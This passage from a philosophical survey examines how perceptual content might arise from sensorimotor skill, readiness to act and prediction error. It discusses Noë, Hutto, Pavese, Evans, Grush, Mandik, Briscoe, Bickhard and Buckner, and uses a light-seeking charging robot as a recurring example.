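The Husserlian view also rejects premise 1, since it grounds content in facts about possible sensations, not in knowledge as Noë does. It deals with error even worse than Silverman's view. When the viewer takes the oval plate for a round one, any movement would still produce the changes in sensation that go with an oval plate. If such facts fixed the content, the viewer would be seeing the plate as oval, and there would be no mistake. Hickerson acknowledges that misperception, illusion and hallucination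 are familiar challenges to the view. The plate example gives Noë a good reason to insist, in a later restatement of his theory, that content is grounded in knowledge of the laws "rather than the mere fact of their obtaining".

Hutto would also drop the appeal to knowledge, because he thinks seeing is more like breathing than like tying shoelaces. People learn to tie their laces and can show others how, but nobody can show anyone how to see. Hutto also points out that a perceiver whose expectations turn out wrong is surprised but goes on seeing, so seeing cannot simply consist of those expectations. This is a fair objection to a theory of what seeing is, but it is almost an advantage for a theory of content, which needs expectations that can turn out wrong.

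In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Erik Myin also gave up the idea that basic perception and action have content, and so can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. Enactivism is a family of views on which perceiving is something a whole organism does in its surroundings, and most enactivists reject inner pictures of the world. On Hutto and Myin's view, an animal's behaviour can still be directed at things without content, which comes later, with language and other shared practices.

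Hutto and Myin reject premise 1 because, on their view, basic perception has no content for anything to supply. They accept that things can still go wrong. Hutto writes that lungs that fail to take in air are not doing what lungs are for, and that nobody would attribute this to a lack of knowledge. But a mistake need not involve a malfunction. When a hungry gull swallows a white pebble that looks like bread, its eyes and beak may be working perfectly. Hutto and Myin can say that the gull failed to get food, but not that it took the pebble for bread. Noë objects that their view, taken literally, implies that nothing in the world shows up for an animal without language, and that such an animal never finds out by sight what is going on around it. Hutto and Myin could reply that only behaviour directed at food needs explaining, but they would still have to explain how content begins with language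 if nothing before language had any.

### Content inside the skill

Premise 2 treats representation and ability as alternatives. Pavese (2020), in *Practical Representation*, argues that the way a representation represents something can depend on abilities, and illustrates this with electronic keyboards. On an ordinary keyboard, playing a certain four-note tune takes four key presses. Another keyboard also has a button that plays two of the notes in sequence, and a third has a button that plays the whole tune. The commands on all three keyboards represent the same tune, but how they represent it depends on what each keyboard can do in a single step.

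The motor system sends commands to the muscles, and with practice it joins separate movements into single units, a process psychologists call chunking. A practised pianist's command for a musical phrase may therefore have fewer parts than a beginner's, although both stand for the same phrase. Pavese calls such commands practical representations.

One objection is that motor commands may not represent anything. Pulling a rifle's trigger starts a chain of events that ends in a shot, and we can explain that chain without representations. Pavese replies that motor commands can misrepresent. A portrait's target is the person the painter meant to paint, its content is the features it gives that person, and it is correct if the person has those features. A motor command's target is the task the agent intends, and its content is the task the command prescribes.

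Pavese's evidence that the two can differ is ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of planned movement. Many patients can explain how to brush their teeth and have no muscle weakness, but when a doctor asks them to mime it, they hold the limb wrongly or mistime the movement. The same patients may pick up a telephone when it rings but not when asked. So they have not lost the ability, and the movements they make on request are organised rather than random. Pavese concludes that the motor system is prescribing a different task from the one the patient intends.

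According to Robertson and Hutto, Neil Levy also holds that skill involves content. In his view, motor representations guide action intelligently, although their content is not propositional, meaning that it does not have the form of a fact. Pavese, an intellectualist, holds that practical representations are ways of grasping facts about how to act, whereas Levy allows that some skilled actions may involve no knowledge of facts.

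Robertson and Hutto object to both on the grounds that the content plays no causal role. A motor command's physical structure moves the muscles, and would move them in the same way whatever the command's content. They think a motor system can be sensitive to what an agent intends without representing it, so apraxia could be a fault in the link between intention and movement. They also cite a 2019 study by Thompson and colleagues in which expert video-game players had acquired very few chunks and used a wider range of action sequences than weaker players. The study suggests that chunking explains only part of skill, but it does not show whether motor commands have content.

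Research on watching other people act may be more relevant. Sinigaglia and Butterfill, in *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*, review evidence that an observer's motor representations help the observer know what someone else is doing, in a way that respects the content of those representations. This would be surprising if that content had no influence. But Sinigaglia and Butterfill add that nobody can yet explain how the influence works.

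Even if Pavese is right about apraxia, rejecting premise 2 in this way does not explain where content comes from. On this account, a motor command is correct if it matches the agent's intention, and Pavese openly assumes that intentions have content. The account therefore cannot explain how the charging robot's state L could have content. L may carry the command "turn left", but the robot has no intention for that command to match. Motor commands are also the wrong kind of content for Noë's purpose, since a command to brush one's teeth can fail while the perception of the toothbrush is accurate.

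### Knowing that as a kind of knowing how

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, turn intellectualism upside down. To know that a dog is in the room, on their account, is to know how to represent that fact, ground the representation in it, use the representation to guide action and store traces of it, and to have exercised this know-how. (By "ground" they mean that the fact justifies the representation, not that it gives the representation content.)

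This seems to help Noë, because it makes knowing how the more basic kind of knowledge. But the first item on Piccinini and Hetherington's list is knowing how to *represent*, so they need to explain what makes a state a representation. They appeal to structural representation, in which relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among the things those states stand for. In the visual cortex, for example, neighbouring columns of cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. On their account, a state represents a fact if it carries information about the fact, the system can activate the state to track the fact, and the state can guide the system's actions with respect to it.

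On this account, a state gets its content partly from the system's ability to track something and act on it. So Piccinini and Hetherington can reject premise 3. Practical knowledge may represent the world and still help explain where content comes from, because the state would not have that content if the system could not use it.

Noë would have to accept the internal models that his theory was meant to avoid. Piccinini and Hetherington identify a state's content with the information it carries under normal sensory conditions, when the system is able to learn, so a state that becomes active under abnormal conditions can be wrong. This account of error requires some way to determine which conditions are normal. If the charging robot had learned among torches as well as lamps, torchlight would be part of its normal conditions, and L would not be wrong when a torch activated it.

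They also disagree with Robertson and Hutto about whether content has any effects. They call it "a kind of causal power" because the system acquired it in order to guide action. This may not satisfy the critics. Learning would explain why the brain has a state with this structure, but the structure, rather than its content, would still move the muscles.

### Understanding without representation

Noë, in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, also rejects premise 2, but proposes a third option. He treats concepts as "skills of access", techniques for reaching what there is, and holds that making judgements is only one way to use them. Visitors to the Taj Mahal who can read the Arabic script at its entrance see words without deciding that they are words, while those who cannot read it have trouble telling the writing from the ornament. A dog walker who shortens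 the leash as another dog approaches shows an understanding of dogs without stopping to think about them. Noë treats sensorimotor skills as a similar form of understanding, more than mere abilities, but denies that perceiving builds representations.

Reading is a persuasive example, partly because people can misread. Someone who takes one word for another has made a mistake, not merely reacted in an unusual way. But no community settles what counts as seeing a plate wrongly, the way writers and readers of Arabic settle what counts as a misreading.

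In *The unbearable rightness of seeing?*, Robertson (2023) argues that skilled action does not always involve understanding, that Noë's idea of conceptual understanding is unstable, and that adopting it would make perception's role in action too intellectual. The original dilemma shows the instability. If this understanding can be wrong about a plate, it seems to be just representation, and if it cannot, it is unclear what it adds to an ability.

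Noë also acknowledges that making knowledge basic is a way to avoid reducing mind to something that is not mind. His theory therefore does not try to explain how something with no understanding could come to have any, so it offers little help in determining whether training has given a robot contentful states.

### Doing it wrongly and doing something else

No one has yet shown that premise 4 is false. Anyone who wants the ability itself to ground content has to do this by explaining how an ability can have correctness conditions. One starting point is that even Hutto agrees that know-how comes with standards. For example, someone who can play table tennis still fails when they miss a shot. But the player may have seen the ball perfectly well, so the failure need not involve being wrong about anything.

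A more basic difficulty is saying what counts as failure. O'Regan and Noë credit an out-of-order missile with "a kind of ineffectual mastery". Hutto asks why we shouldn't say that it has effective mastery of different laws. If it turns right whenever the aeroplane appears on the left, it is effective at steering away from aeroplanes. Comparing the two missiles' behaviour won't show which one is broken, because that depends on what their makers built them for.

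The charging robot raises the same problem. Suppose someone swaps the wires to its wheels, so that it now turns right whenever L is on. It might be exercising its old skill wrongly, or it might have become competent at avoiding light. To call its new behaviour wrong, we need a standard that stays the same when the behaviour changes. The engineer's wishes could supply one, but only for derived content. The robot's own intention would avoid that restriction, but we would then have to explain the intention's content.

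Such a standard would also have to separate being wrong from being unable to act. If the robot's wheels slip on a wet floor, it does not reach the charger, even though L was accurate about where the light was. If the robot follows a torch away from the charger, its wheels turn as they should, but L was inaccurate if it means "the lamp is on the left". The robot fails to recharge in both cases, so the outcome alone does not show whether it misrepresented anything.

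Being wrong about something in particular requires more than one skill. A person who has one way of dealing with round plates and another way of dealing with oval ones can mistakenly treat an oval plate as round by using the first skill on it. The robot has no separate way of dealing with torches, so it cannot mistake a torch for something else in this sense. The disjunction problem returns even for the person, who sometimes uses the first skill on oval plates too. Counting how often the person uses it on each kind of plate would not settle what the skill is for, because someone could be fooled most of the time. What it is for would have to depend on more than its present use, perhaps on how the person corrects mistakes or on the past successes that explain why the person has the skill.

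## Spatial content from readiness to act

The ability to reach for things comes with something close to a correctness condition, because the hand goes to a particular place and misses if the object is somewhere else. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this connection to explain how perception comes to be about places.

When someone hears a sound to the left, "left" means to the left of their own body. Evans held that such terms get their meaning partly from their connections with action. Hearing the sound as to the left consists partly in being ready to turn, point or reach that way, even if the hearer does none of these things. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and someone could measure that delay and correctly announce "left" every time without hearing the sound as coming from anywhere. For Evans, an input has spatial meaning for an animal only if it belongs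 to a complex network of links between what the animal senses and what it does.

This readiness is not for particular muscle contractions. There are indefinitely many ways to get a hand to a given spot, and Evans suspected that only spatial descriptions such as "walking forward two feet" would capture what they share. The same actions also serve all the senses, since people can reach for what they see, hear or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Evans's conclusion: "There is only one egocentric space, because there is only one behavioural space." (Egocentric space is space as laid out around the perceiver's body.)

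Evans applied this to a question that William Molyneux asked John Locke in the late seventeenth century. Could a person born blind, who knew cubes and spheres by touch, tell them apart by sight on first gaining vision? Locke and Berkeley thought not, because the person would still have to learn which sights go with which sensations of touch. Evans thought the person could, provided they saw things laid out in space, because sight would then draw on the same readiness to act as touch.

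### Rhythm and the sonic guide

In *Skill and Spatial Content*, Rick Grush developed Evans's remarks into what he calls the skill theory. On this theory, a brain state can represent something because it helps carry out a suitable skill.

Grush begins with rhythm. People who feel their own pulse can wave a hand in time with it. A heart-rate monitor may give them a more exact figure, but reading that figure doesn't enable them to wave in time. Grush then imagines a man to whom a slow electrical pulse feels like steady warmth, and a faster one like greater warmth. The man can tell the rates apart, but if he cannot nod along, Grush doubts that he feels the pulsing at all. Most people can nod along to a siren or a flashing lamp, which gives them a reason to count both as pulsing, although one is a sound and the other a light.

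The sonic guide is a real device that applies the same idea to space. A blind person wears it on the head, and it sends out a tone too high to hear and turns the echoes into audible sounds. Nearer objects produce lower notes, and weaker echoes produce quieter ones. Grass sounds fuzzier than concrete, and an object's direction determines when its sound reaches each ear.

Grush imagines a blind woman, Toni, who has used the guide from birth. When she hears middle C at 35 decibels, she hears an object of a certain size at a certain distance, and could turn to face it or hit it with a dart. Someone using the guide for the first time hears the same note and has no idea where to throw. Yet some neurons in the newcomer's auditory cortex fire when, and only when, an object is at a particular place, because that is when the guide plays that note. This correlation exists from the first minute, but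 the newcomer hears objects in space only later, so the correlation alone can't give the sounds their spatial content. Grush thinks the difference is that, with practice, the sounds begin to guide turning and reaching without the newcomer having to work out where the object is.

Toni is imaginary, but someone new to the sonic guide would almost certainly be lost, and this is enough to defeat the simple correlation theory. Grush's positive conclusion is less secure, because practice changes more than readiness to act. The wearer also learns how the sounds change as the head turns, which O'Regan and Noë would consider the important part. Practice might also give some brain states the function of registering places. Grush rejects evolutionary explanations because none of Toni's ancestors wore a sonic guide, but that objection would not apply to a function acquired through learning.

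Grush applies the skill theory to sight by describing Hugh, who since birth has worn goggles that show him moving coloured shapes unaffected by his own movements. On the skill theory, Hugh sees colours but doesn't see them as arranged in space. This seems impossible to imagine. Grush replies that people can't switch off their spatial skills, just as they can't hear their native language as noise. Toni, he adds, would find it equally impossible to imagine middle C coming from nowhere. This reply is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show what Hugh would experience. An image also has structure that a single note lacks, and Hugh's brain might learn which parts of the image are neighbours from the way shapes drift across it.

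### Too many possible responses

The philosopher Mohan Matthen objected to theories that ground spatial content in readiness to act, arguing that there is no single proper response to what one perceives. A person who sees a cup may drink from it, wash it or ignore it. If every percept goes with many dispositions to act, and these change with the perceiver's mood, the dispositions seem too variable and too coarse to fix a precise location.

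Grush answers, in later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, by separating the type of action from its details. Whether someone grabs the cup or pushes it away depends on what they want. But if they grab it, their hand must go to a particular place, and only dispositions about such details give the percept its spatial content.

Grush also proposes a mechanism. Suppose that a person's eyes point 10 degrees to the left and an object appears 10 degrees to the right of where they are looking. The object is straight ahead of the head, exactly as it would be if the eyes pointed forward and the object appeared in the centre. A reach has to treat the two cases alike. On Grush's proposal, the cortex combines signals from the senses with signals about posture to compute a list of values, B₁ to Bₙ, that sorts such combinations into useful groups. Each type of action has its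 own list of connection strengths, w₁ to wₙ, and the brain works out the details of the movement by multiplying and adding:

movement = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

When the perceiver decides to point instead of grasp, the w's change but the B's stay the same. The B's therefore prepare the perceiver for many actions at that place without favouring any, which answers Matthen's objection as far as location is concerned. Grush's *Space, time and objects* takes the mathematics from Alexandre Pouget's work on "basis functions".

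The mechanism also helps explain why paralysed patients with locked-in syndrome still see things on their left. If the damage is in the brain stem or spinal cord, the cortex can still compute the B's, so Grush predicts that spatial perception will survive. This is a better reply than comparing the patients to skiers in summer. But it makes readiness a state of the cortex that *would* guide a movement if the connections were intact, and such a state is a representation by most standards. Grush can accept this because, unlike Noë, he set out to explain representation rather than do without it.

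Susan Hurley raised a deeper worry, which she called the "myth of the giving". If perception gets its spatial content from action, we still have to explain where action gets its own. Evans would reply that neither gets it from the other, because perception and action acquire spatial content together, as parts of one network. A simpler reply is that an arm that moves left does so whether or not anything represents the movement, so part of what the theory relies on is plain physical fact. The claim that the arm moves left *for the cup* is harder to account for.

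### When sensation leaves the direction open

Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, makes a more modest case for the role of action. On a common view in neuroscience, a state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. Content then depends only on inputs, but Mandik argues that inputs sometimes don't determine what a person perceives.

In one experiment that Mandik cites, people moved a pen over a tablet and felt a tap on one fingertip whenever the pen crossed a line of a figure they couldn't see. They could identify the figure, but people who only received the taps could not. A tap carries no information about where the pen is, so the people moving the pen had to use both the taps and their own movements to identify the shape.

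Mandik also built a small Lego robot, Tanky Jr., that steers towards light with a single sensor, much as the charging robot does. One reading from one sensor can't show which side the light is on, so Tanky Jr. swings its sensor right, stores the reading, swings it left and compares the two readings. To use the comparison, it has to keep track of which reading came from which side. In one version, touch sensors at either end of the swing supplied this information. In another, Mandik removed them, and the program relied on an efference copy, a record of the commands it had sent. Both versions found a torch's spot of light equally well.

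Mandik therefore adds a second way for a state to represent something, which is to have the function of *causing* it. A command to swing left has the function of causing a leftward movement, so it represents left, and its copy inherits that content. The copy and a brighter reading together yield "light on the left".

The robot shows that this works as engineering, but the functions of its states come from Mandik's program, so any content they have is derived. Mandik also simulated creatures whose networks evolved without anyone setting their connection strengths. Those with efference copies didn't consistently find more food than those with only a food sensor. Mandik suspects that they needed a memory to compare two readings. The evidence from human vision is stronger. If you press gently on the side of your eye, the scene jumps, although the eye moves less than in many ordinary glances.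 No command to the eye muscles accompanies the push, so the brain doesn't allow for the movement. This complements the finding that people with paralysed eyes see the scene shift when they send the command without the movement.

Unlike Grush, Mandik thinks action is sufficient for spatial content but not necessary. A creature with a light sensor on each side could get a light's direction from the difference between the two readings, without relying on movement. Grush would say this difference is mere information, like the newcomer's middle C. Mandik can reply that the creature's state has the function of registering light on a particular side, whereas the newcomer's neurons have no such function yet. The dispute then depends on whether a state could acquire that function without ever guiding action. This seems unlikely in most cases, because knowing where the light is would rarely benefit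 a creature that never acted on it.

### Acting well while things look wrong

Ward, Roberts and Clark (2011), in *Knowing What We Can Do*, ask readers to imagine a creature that sees the world upside down but acts in it perfectly, plans difficult climbs and is never surprised when the climbs succeed. They doubt that anyone can really imagine this. If they are right, the way things look to a creature can't be completely independent of its ability to act successfully.

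Experiments with goggles that swap left and right make the case less clear. After long practice, wearers act fluently again. Hurley and Noë think the world looks the right way round by then. The psychologist Charles Harris thought it still looks reversed and wearers have become used to it, like people who learn to read mirror writing. On his view, practice changes the felt position of the body. A cup on the right still looks as if it is on the left, but when the wearer reaches right for it, the hand now feels as if it is moving left.

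If Harris is correct, the case is awkward for Evans, who understood readiness in terms of overt behaviour. The wearer is ready to reach right for a cup that looks to be on the left. Evans could say that the relevant readiness is to reach where the hand *feels* as if it is going, but that feeling has its own spatial content.

### Sight for experience and sight for action

Brain damage can separate seeing from acting more sharply. A patient known as DF can't say whether a pencil in front of her is upright or level, but when she posts a card through a slot, she turns it to the correct angle. People with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem, seeing objects well but misreaching for those at the edge of their vision. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that the brain has two visual systems, one for conscious sight and one for guiding movement. They also hold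 that the action system locates objects relative to the body, while the system for conscious sight locates them relative to one another. The philosopher Andy Clark inferred "a deep and abiding dissociation" between what people consciously see and what guides their movements.

Briscoe (2009), in *Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception*, replies that Clark has attacked a different claim. Evans's view implies that seeing where things are requires some capacity to act on them, not that conscious sight guides every action, so DF's skilled movements are no counterexample. Optic ataxia would be a counterexample if the patients had lost all visual control of action, but they still control their eye movements and walking, and can generally reach for stationary objects they look at directly.

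Briscoe's reply works for Evans, but DF is still a problem for anyone who treats readiness as enough for *conscious* spatial perception. Visual input prepares her hand for the slot's angle in the detail Grush requires, yet she doesn't see the angle. It seems better to say that her visual states have spatial content of which she is unaware. For awareness, Ward and colleagues require more than readiness, and hold that conscious seeing consists in knowing directly what one could do. Most people can tell at a glance whether they could put a finger on each side of the slot, whereas DF would have to try before she could say. Because Ward and colleagues define conscious seeing by the perceiver's goals and plans, their account can't explain where content comes from in a system that does not yet have goals or plans.

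Illusions provided the other main evidence for two spatial codes. A disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995 Aglioti and colleagues made a solid version of this display. They asked people to show the disc's size with finger and thumb, and compared these estimates with the width of people's grip as they reached for the disc. The illusion changed the estimates by 2.5 millimetres and the grip by 1.6. Milner and Goodale took this difference as support for separate codes. But the illusion still affected the grip, and Briscoe cites later studies in which it did so fully when people used one eye or their left hand.

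Briscoe's own explanation is that both systems locate things relative to the body, but conscious sight draws on more depth cues, including some that mislead it in artificial displays. This shared way of locating things also explains how the systems cooperate. If they located things differently, it would be unclear how conscious sight could specify which object the hand should pick up. Milner and Goodale suggest that conscious sight marks the target on an early visual map that both systems share. But people can also reach for an object just after it has disappeared, when there is nothing on that map to mark.

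The evidence up to 2009 therefore doesn't refute Evans, but it also doesn't establish that readiness to act is part of what makes sight spatial. We would also expect a shared code if we first located things by sight and then used those locations to guide the hand.

### Doubts about a single space

Evans and Briscoe both assume that perceivers place things in a coherent space around the body. Glennerster and Stazicker, in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, describe an experiment that challenges this. People in virtual reality compared the distances of objects, two at a time, in a scene that expanded around them. Their answers were highly repeatable, but no single map could produce them all. In the pattern the paper gives, people judged A to be farther than B and B farther than D, which implies that A is farther than D. But they also judged C to be farther than A and D farther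 than C, which implies that D is farther than A.

Glennerster and Stazicker suggest that the brain stores a very large number of past states instead of a map. Each state includes the person's sensory input and task at the time. The brain finds the stored state most like the present one, produces the output that goes with it, and enters a new state. Movements therefore link the states into a network. Since the task is part of each state, different comparisons can use different information and give conflicting answers.

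An expanding room is an unusual setting for testing ordinary vision, and judging distances is a different task from reaching. Still, the result weakens Evans's inference that all the senses share one space because they guide the actions of one body. If sight alone doesn't yield a consistent layout, the fact that sight and touch guide the same hand gives little assurance that they agree. The result is less threatening to the claim that readiness to act gives perception its spatial content. The stored states are representations connected by movements, so the proposal drops the map but keeps the link with action.

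### Beyond location

Grush left open how far the skill theory extends beyond space, although his own example of rhythm already goes beyond it. Ward and colleagues extend their version to colour. They discuss experiments in which people wore goggles whose lenses were blue on the left half and yellow on the right. At first, a white wall looked blue or yellow depending on where the wearer's eyes pointed, but after several weeks it looked white again. According to Ward and colleagues, what the wearers lost and regained was their readiness to sort and track things by colour. But people may sort the wall with white things *because* it looks white, and the experiment doesn't show whether the readiness or the look comes first.

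The theory has difficulty accounting for content about kinds of object because Grush answered Matthen's objection by counting only the details of an action, which depend on where a thing is rather than what it is. A hand goes to the same place for a cup as for a convincing plastic copy. Whether someone drinks from an object or throws it away might help to show what they take it to be, but Grush set aside such variable types of action.

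The charging robot's state L makes the robot turn left, which favours giving L a content such as "to the left". The robot would make the same turn for a lamp, a torch or a charger, so its readiness to turn doesn't determine what L represents as being there. Even the spatial content is doubtful by Evans's standard, because he required a complex network of connections between sensing and acting, and L has only one.

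## Content from prediction and the detection of error

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists base a theory of content on the ability to notice failed expectations. Perceiving something creates expectations about what will happen next, and a creature that notices when they fail can find out that it was wrong without anyone interpreting it. For example, someone who reaches for a convincing plastic cup moves their hand to the right place, but discovers their mistake when the cup weighs almost nothing.

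### A prediction and its error

Control engineers distinguish two kinds of internal model. An inverse model computes the command that should produce a desired result. A forward model receives a copy of the command and predicts the sensation that will follow. Animals probably need forward models because signals from the eyes and muscles arrive late, so a fast reach is well under way before the first feedback arrives.

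The charging robot has no forward model, but an engineer could add a very simple one:

ŝ = s + wm

e = s′ − ŝ

new w = w + ηem

Here s is the light sensor's present reading, m is the copy of the motor command (in degrees of leftward turn), and ŝ is the predicted next reading. The model is a single number, w, which is the predicted increase in brightness per degree of leftward turn. The actual next reading is s′, the prediction error is e, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

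Suppose the sensor reads 40, w is 0.5, and L comes on. The robot sends the command to turn 10 degrees left, and the model predicts a reading of 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 45. The sensor then reads 43, so e is −2. With η at 0.005, the new w is 0.5 + 0.005 × (−2) × 10 = 0.4. If the robot made the same turn from the same spot again, the model would predict 44 and the error would be half as large. After a few more repetitions, w would settle close to 0.3, the actual change in brightness per degree there. The next reading supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Next-word prediction has the same advantage, though it doesn't involve m.

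The robot could also remove the error by turning about 7 degrees further, which would bring the reading up to 45 and leave w unchanged. In that case 45 was a target and belongs with commands rather than reports. The subtraction is the same either way, so what the system changes in response determines whether a mismatch means that it was wrong or only that it has not finished.

Grush's emulation theory gives forward models a larger role. It holds that the brain builds circuits, called emulators, that model the body and its surroundings. During movement, the emulators receive copies of the motor commands and run in parallel with the body, and the brain combines their output with the incoming sensory signals. If the robot weighted its model's prediction and its sensor's reading equally, it would estimate the brightness at 44. The emulators can also run while the body is still, which produces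 imagery and lets the brain try out a plan. Grush still holds that readiness to act makes perception spatial, so his theory adds emulators to the skill theory but keeps that part of it.

Rorot (2020), in *Explaining “spatial purport of perception”*, revises the skill theory further using predictive processing, which treats the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the errors. Rorot draws especially on active inference, the version in which movement is another way of making predictions come true, as when the robot turned further. Rorot calls the result the Predictive and Hierarchical Skill Theory and intends it to explain how places appear in experience, including cases that Grush's mechanism leaves out. Readiness to reach left might then consist in predicting how the reach will feel. But this makes it more important to distinguish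 reports from commands, since the theory uses one kind of state for both.

### Lifting a cup and imagining it

Pezzulo argues in *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* that predictions made to control action were the first representations. In Pezzulo's model, the brain pairs inverse models with forward models and has different pairs for lifting full and empty cups. If a cup looks empty, the pair for empty cups starts the lift. If the lifter then feels more strain than that pair predicted, the pair for full cups has made the better prediction and takes over. The lifter now handles the cup as full. This is procedural knowledge of the cup's weight, and it lasts about as long as the lift.

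The same models can run offline, with movement suppressed and sensory input ignored. Someone who wants to say which of two cups is heavier can simulate lifting each. Typists may find it easiest to say which finger presses the Ctrl key by imagining pressing it. Pezzulo claims that offline simulation produces declarative knowledge, or knowledge that something is so, with the same content as the know-how behind it. Simulation is less reliable than acting, because an imagined lift can't fail in a way that teaches the lifter something new.

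Pezzulo cites a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who could not imagine hand movements without making them, and was unaware of making them. In another study, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex improved people's judgments of whether they could reach an object. Imagining an action and carrying it out seem to share mechanisms. But this evidence does not show that people's knowledge of a cup consists in simulating lifting it, and most people could answer a question about the capital of Jamaica without simulating anything. Pezzulo suggests that they might simulate saying the answer, but admits that this is speculative.

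If one mechanism produces both know-how and knowledge of facts, the dilemma Noë faced looks less severe, but it doesn't go away. A forward model is supposed to represent how sensation will change, so we still need to know what makes ŝ a prediction and not just a number that the robot subtracts from another. Pezzulo's answer is that a representation is correct if the action it supports succeeds. But an action can fail for reasons other than an incorrect representation, as when the robot's wheels slipped on a wet floor. In one of Pezzulo's examples, a grasp fails because the cup is out of reach, although the grasping model contains no information about distance.

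### Indications of what is possible

In *Interactivism*, Bickhard tries to build representation out of parts that don't yet represent anything. A frog may have two flies and a worm within range while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. It has to select one action, so it needs internal states, which Bickhard calls indications, that track what it could do now. An indication amounts to a claim about the present situation, for example, that flicking the tongue a certain way would lead to eating. The claim can be false, and if the frog acts on it and doesn't eat, the failure affects the frog's internal state.

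Something has to set up the indication, perhaps a process in the frog's visual system that ends in state A when there is a fly in a certain direction and in state B when there isn't. On many theories, A would represent the fly. For Bickhard, A merely puts the frog in *contact* with flies, and the *content* lies in what A leads the frog to expect. The frog survives because flies usually produce A, but it doesn't have to represent that they do.

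L would then be a state of contact, and it wouldn't matter whether a lamp or a torch produced it. If L led the robot to expect more light after a left turn, the content would be "turning left will make it brighter". O'Regan and Noë's laws also supported this reading of L, because the expectation is a record of one of those laws.

Bickhard extends this account to objects by linking many indications together. A child can look at a toy block from one side, turn it, look at another side, or drop it. Each of these possibilities leads to the others, and the whole set survives when the child leaves the room or puts the block in a box, though not when someone burns it. To represent the block is to have this stable web of expectations.

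Bickhard considers it a great advantage of his account that the organism can detect its own errors. According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can check their representations, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare them with the world. Bickhard replies that checking an expectation about the future requires no such comparison, since the organism can act and see what happens. He also claims that rival theories can't explain error detection, and so can't explain learning from error. This claim goes too far, because a learner needs a signal that tends to occur when it is wrong, and it can have one without access to what its states are about.

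### Where learning is heading

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) wants an account on which animals can represent kinds of things as well as opportunities for their next move. The obstacle is a dilemma for theories that derive a state's content from what it correlated with during learning. If the correlation must be perfect, content is definite, but the learner can never have been wrong while learning. Real learners make mistakes throughout, and human experts keep improving for decades. A looser correlation allows for mistakes, but too many things then qualify as the content. A bird's state might have correlated, more or less closely, with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which went with getting fed.

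Buckner's solution is to define a representation's content by where learning is heading. The content is the property that error-correcting learning makes the representation systematically likely to indicate *better*, in the animal's environment, if learning changes it at all. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past settles whether her representation meant "cat" or "cat or tiger". But like most children, she was going to learn the difference, so her representation was already about cats, and she was wrong about the tiger.

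A reviewer asked why the child's representation shouldn't be on its way to meaning "tiger" rather than "cat". Buckner replies that it depends on which change is in fact overwhelmingly more likely, and allows that at some ages a representation might be poised between the two meanings and later split. Content is then sometimes unsettled, which seems acceptable because a small child's idea of a cat may well be unsettled too.

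Buckner avoids a circular definition by having the system compute its errors from simpler states. If error instead meant failing to match the content, the definition would be circular, because the content depends on error. A person who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers but finds neither. The system only has to detect that these expected sensations are missing, not that it is coming to represent ducks. It may then give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Changes that make its predictions worse lead to further errors and further changes, so the changes that last are mostly those that bring it closer to tracking ducks. The simpler states already have modest contents, which Buckner attributes to evolution or conditioning, so the theory explains how content grows richer but leaves its origin to other theories.

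Buckner illustrates the process with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its next input from its last one. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input layer, so it can't memorise everything. Prediction errors cause it to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes, and the shortage of units makes it merge patterns that lead to the same outcome. William James described the first effect in himself when he wrote that claret and Burgundy tasted almost identical until he had practised telling them apart, and that small differences then seemed large.

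A frog that keeps snapping at pellets forever, however often they turn out not to be flies, gets no content from prediction and the detection of error. Buckner attributes being fooled indefinitely to a fault in the animal's contents.

Suppose that the robot also learns to predict whether its battery will receive current at the end of each trip, and that people often shine torches into the pen. Trips towards torches end without current, so the robot's predictions fail. If the robot can use the steeper climb in brightness near the lamp to tell it from a torch, these errors will gradually stop L from coming on for torches. In that case, L was about the lamp all along, and following a torch was a mistake. But as long as the lamp hangs over the charger, no error separates "lamp" from "charger". If someone kept moving the lamp, the robot would make errors, but with one light sensor it could learn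 nothing from them, and Buckner doesn't allow content to draw distinctions that a system could never learn to make. The account therefore reduces the indeterminacy only as far as the environment and the sensors permit.

### Chimpanzees, ravens and a peephole

Buckner tests the theory on a dispute that had divided animal psychologists for two decades. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee into an enclosure from opposite sides. Subordinates tended to take food that a barrier hid from the dominant. Some psychologists concluded that chimpanzees represent what others *see*. Sceptics replied that the animals need only represent *line of gaze*, an unobstructed line from the other's eyes to the food. Both sides accepted the data but could not agree on an experiment that would settle the dispute.

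Buckner tests whether an animal represents seeing by finding out which signs of seeing it can learn to use. An animal that represents seeing should be able to learn a new sign that involves no visible gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner tried this with ravens, which hide food and behave differently when a competitor is watching. Each raven first learned to look through a peephole and steal food that it had seen an experimenter hide. Later it hid its own food beside a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven behind the window and no other raven was visible. The birds guarded their food much as they did when a competitor watched through an open window, and differently from when the window was closed and they could only hear a competitor.

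Line of gaze can't explain this, because there was no gaze to follow. Buckner proposes that the ravens were surprised that peeping was useful in the same way as watching openly, merged their representations of the two situations, and so came to treat the peephole as a danger to their own food.

Some sceptics remain unconvinced, and the ravens may indeed have represented a spot from which others can steal, without representing that anyone sees. The surprise is also a conjecture, since the experiment recorded how the birds hid food and not how they learned. Still, experimenters could use the theory to design a further test, in which they give the animal evidence that it is wrong and observe which way its behaviour shifts.

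### Sensations compared with sensations

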